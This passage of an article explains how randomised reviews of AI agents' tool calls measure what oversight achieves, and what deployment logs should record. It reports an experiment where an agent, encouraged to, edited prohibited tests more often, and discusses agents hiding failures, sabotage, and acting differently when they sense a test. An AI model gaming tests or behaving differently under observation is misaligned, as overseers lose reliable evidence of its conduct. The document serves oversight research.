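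The other two effects are harder because few recorded runs match the policy in question. If an agent proposes ten calls, the chance that none of them gets a review is 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use structural nested mean models, another of Robins's methods, which correct each run's outcome instead of discarding the runs that don't match. For a policy π, the average outcome is

average of [ Y + Σ (π − A) · b ]

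where the sum runs over the calls in a run. A is 1 if the call got a review, π is 1 if the policy would have reviewed it, and b is the blip at that point when later reviews follow π. In the example, 72.5% of the randomised runs succeed. To find the success rate without reviews, the formula subtracts 30 points for every review of a first call (half of the runs) and for every review of a second call that follows an unreviewed first one (a quarter). That takes off 22.5 points and leaves 50%, which is correct.

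The analyst estimates b from the data by finding values that, once subtracted, leave no difference between reviewed and unreviewed calls with the same history. This requires a model of what b depends on. For the retail experiment, the model had 24 hand-picked inputs, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had returned an error. If the value of a review depends on something else, such as how confused the customer is, the estimates and their confidence intervals can be wrong.

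### Which calls were worth reviewing

In the retail experiment, each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times each, for a total of 2,280 randomised runs per agent. For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, reviewing calls helped whether they looked up information or changed an order. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for customers' account details helped.

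Sawarni and colleagues then used the GPT-5 nano runs to predict the gain from nine review policies, each of which reviews only one family of calls. They checked the predictions by running each policy 456 times. Both methods found a gain for all nine, and the direct estimate fell inside the prediction's 95% interval for eight. The direct check took over 4,000 runs, and a tenth policy would have needed 456 more, while the randomised runs can be reused to predict the gain from any policy the model can describe. The agreement is encouraging, but wide intervals make agreement more likely, and the result provides little evidence about whether the model would hold on other tasks.

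Another experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which the agent does tasks such as setting reminders and sending messages. Each agent had 3,096 runs, scored with partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call to a time or calculation tool raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing a call to the tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The 6.9 points are the effect of one review when later reviews are still randomised, so they don't measure the gain from always reviewing timestamp calls.

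This result may also be due to chance. The experiment covered 33 tools, and the intervals are not adjusted for that many comparisons. If reviews did nothing for any tool and the estimates were independent, at least one estimate would still be this far from zero about 45% of the time. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such results as candidates for a separate trial in which researchers choose the comparison beforehand.

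The same design can measure what makes an agent behave worse. In a third experiment, Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve coding problems, some of which had contradictory tests. After each failed attempt, a coin flip determined whether it got a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. The encouragement raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9).

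That doesn't establish that an agent becomes easier to corrupt as it runs out of attempts. Runs end when the agent succeeds, reports the contradiction or breaks the rule, so the runs that reach a fifth failure are a selected group. The two intervals also overlap.

### Running the same moment twice

A randomised experiment shows the net effect of reviews, but not how many runs they rescue and how many they spoil. In a simulator, researchers can find out by copying each run and continuing it both with and without a review.

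Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with Qwen3-14B on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. At a chosen moment they sometimes showed the agent an out-of-date observation. They then split the run into two copies with the same history, and in one of them had the agent look again at its surroundings. These are the results for 106 tasks when the agent looked again straight away:

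| Observation | Rescued by looking again | Spoiled by looking again | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Two steps out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

An ordinary experiment could have found the 6.6 points, but it could not have identified the ten tasks that the second look turned from successes into failures. Neither net effect is clearly different from zero. The counts are meaningful because the agent always chose its most likely next word. If it had sampled at random, two copies could have ended differently by chance, and the researchers would have needed to run each one many times.

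The second look often helped even when it gave the agent no new information. In a later test, looking again turned ten failed tasks into successes. Eight of those ten still succeeded when the researchers let the agent look but hid what it saw.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small program on these pairs to decide when the agent should look again. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the program raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3 points (0.67 to 5.67). It rescued 11 runs and spoiled 2. The researchers had corrupted an observation in three quarters of the runs, so the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller. The program did only 1 point better (−0.67 to 2.67) than a simpler one that looked for anomalies and stepped in about as often, so it isn't clear that predicting the benefit of a second look works better than detecting anomalies.

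Copying works only where researchers can copy everything. Nobody can send a real customer the same message twice from the same moment, or make a payment in one branch and not in the other. A company can still randomise its interventions, however.

### Randomising whole sessions

Arena, a company that ranks AI models on its users' own tasks, runs a live service called Agent Arena that picks the agent's main model at random for each session. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks. Unlike a router, random assignment doesn't send hard tasks mainly to the larger models. A model's score is its average result minus that of a baseline, usually an equal mix of all the models. A company can use these scores to choose a model for a session, but not to decide at which step to intervene.

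Two of the scores were misleading despite the randomisation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that one measured how well a model fixed mistakes after a user corrected it, and the other how quickly it recovered from errors in commands. Both therefore left out sessions without mistakes. Suppose one model needs correction in 10% of sessions and fixes half of those mistakes, while another needs it in 40% and fixes 80%. The second scores higher, but leaves a mistake unfixed in 8% of sessions, compared with 5% for the first.

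Models were assigned at random, but the assigned model then affected which sessions counted. In September and October 2026, Arena changed the scores so that turns and commands without mistakes count in a model's favour. Sawarni and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping calls only by what the software had recorded before randomisation.

### What randomised reviews leave open

Randomising reviews lets a developer measure the effect of reviews, but not the effect of the agent's own choices, which were not randomised. In the log that Ren and Ahn studied, ordinary answers failed 15.7% of the time when the agent had skipped its thinking step, and almost never when it had not. They caution that the missing step may accompany failures without causing them. A developer would have to randomise the thinking step itself to find out whether skipping it causes failures.

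The coin flip can't easily serve as an instrument for the action either, because a reviewer may also ask the customer a question whose answer can help with every later step.

Sawarni and colleagues suggest using blips to find the decisions that contribute most to failure. This can mislead, because a small blip may mean either that the agent was right or that the reviewer couldn't tell it was wrong. The reviewer in the retail experiment couldn't look anything up in the shop's database. If the agent got a fact wrong and only the database could reveal the error, a review might change nothing, and the blip would be near zero even though the decision had ruined the run.

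Reviews provide even less evidence about an agent's motives. An agent might propose deleting a test because it misread the task or because it wanted to hide a failure. If the reviewer blocks the deletion, the outcome and the estimated effect are the same either way. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to change something that would affect the agent's behaviour under only one of them, such as whether deleting the test would hide the failure.

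### Cost and risk in live use

Assigning reviews by a fair coin sends half of all calls to a reviewer, which is expensive if the reviewer is a person. If each call is reviewed with probability e, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/(e(1 − e)). At e = 5%, the experiment needs about 5.3 times as many calls as at 50% for the same precision, but only about half as many reviews. A low e therefore suits a deployed agent, which makes many calls.

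The other drawback is that calls left unreviewed by chance may do harm. The probability of review can depend on the history, so a company could review calls more often when they look risky and always review those that look irreversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls appear to be irreversible, so this would exempt very few from randomisation. But the exempted calls would have no overlap, so the company couldn't use the experiment to measure the value of reviews where mistakes do the most harm. It could still randomise a second review of these calls on top of the compulsory one.

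Measuring a review's effect on rare events takes far more data than any of these experiments had. Suppose serious violations follow 1 in 1,000 unreviewed calls, and a review halves that rate. An experiment would need about 47,000 calls with a review and 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Around 70 serious violations would occur during the experiment. Companies are likely to measure milder, more common mistakes instead, but a reviewer who is good at catching those may not be good at catching sabotage.

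The evidence so far comes from simulations with fairly small models. In two of Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model reviewed a weaker one. The most capable agents have no stronger model to review them, and they make fewer of the mistakes that a reviewer can easily spot. Sawarni and colleagues leave open whether the effects shrink as agents improve.

Agents may also notice the reviews. When a reviewer replaces a call, the agent can see that a different call ran. Its reaction is part of the measured effect, which is fine as long as reviews work the same way after the experiment. But an agent used to having half its calls reviewed may become careless or more cautious, and behave differently when the company cuts reviews to 2%. If the agent keeps notes from one run to the next, reviews in one run also affect later runs, which breaks the fourth assumption. An agent that takes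 frequent reviews as a sign of a test may behave as it does in tests.

### What a log should contain

Many of these problems are easier to prevent when the developer designs the log than to repair afterwards. A log that supports later inference would hold at least the following:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The action the agent proposed and the one that ran | corrections make the agent look safer than it is |
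| What the agent and the reviewer could see at that moment | the analyst can't adjust for what prompted their choices |
| The probability of each random choice, and its result | the analyst has to guess the weights |
| Every point where a review could have happened, including those where it didn't | reviewed actions have nothing to be compared with |
| Who or what intervened, and why | random reviews get mixed up with reviews prompted by danger |
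| The time and order of steps, and the session they belong to | causes and effects run together |
| The versions of the model, instructions, router and reviewer | an average covers several different policies |
| The outcome, or the reason it is missing | silence counts as success |

Suppose an agent proposes a destructive command in 5% of its calls, and reviewers replace four out of five of those commands with harmless ones. A log of executed commands would show a destructive command in only 1% of calls. That lower rate wouldn't justify fewer reviews, because the reviews reduced it from 5%.

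Existing logs have several of these gaps. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests on its public interface into sessions. It can't see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later, and it can't always tell real use from tests. Ren and Ahn used logs that recorded the order of an agent's steps but not how long each one took, so they could check for missing steps but not slow ones.

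It is important to record what a reviewer saw, because the reviewer may have seen much less than the analyst assumes. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed their AI evaluators only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text. The evaluators found contradictions in 2 of 20 reports when they read only these excerpts, and in 19 when they read the same reports in full.

The reason for an intervention should be logged before anyone knows the result, because an explanation written afterwards is likely to be shaped by the outcome. If a classifier triggered the review, the log should include its score and the threshold. An analyst can then compare calls that scored just above the threshold with those just below it, since the two groups were probably about equally dangerous.
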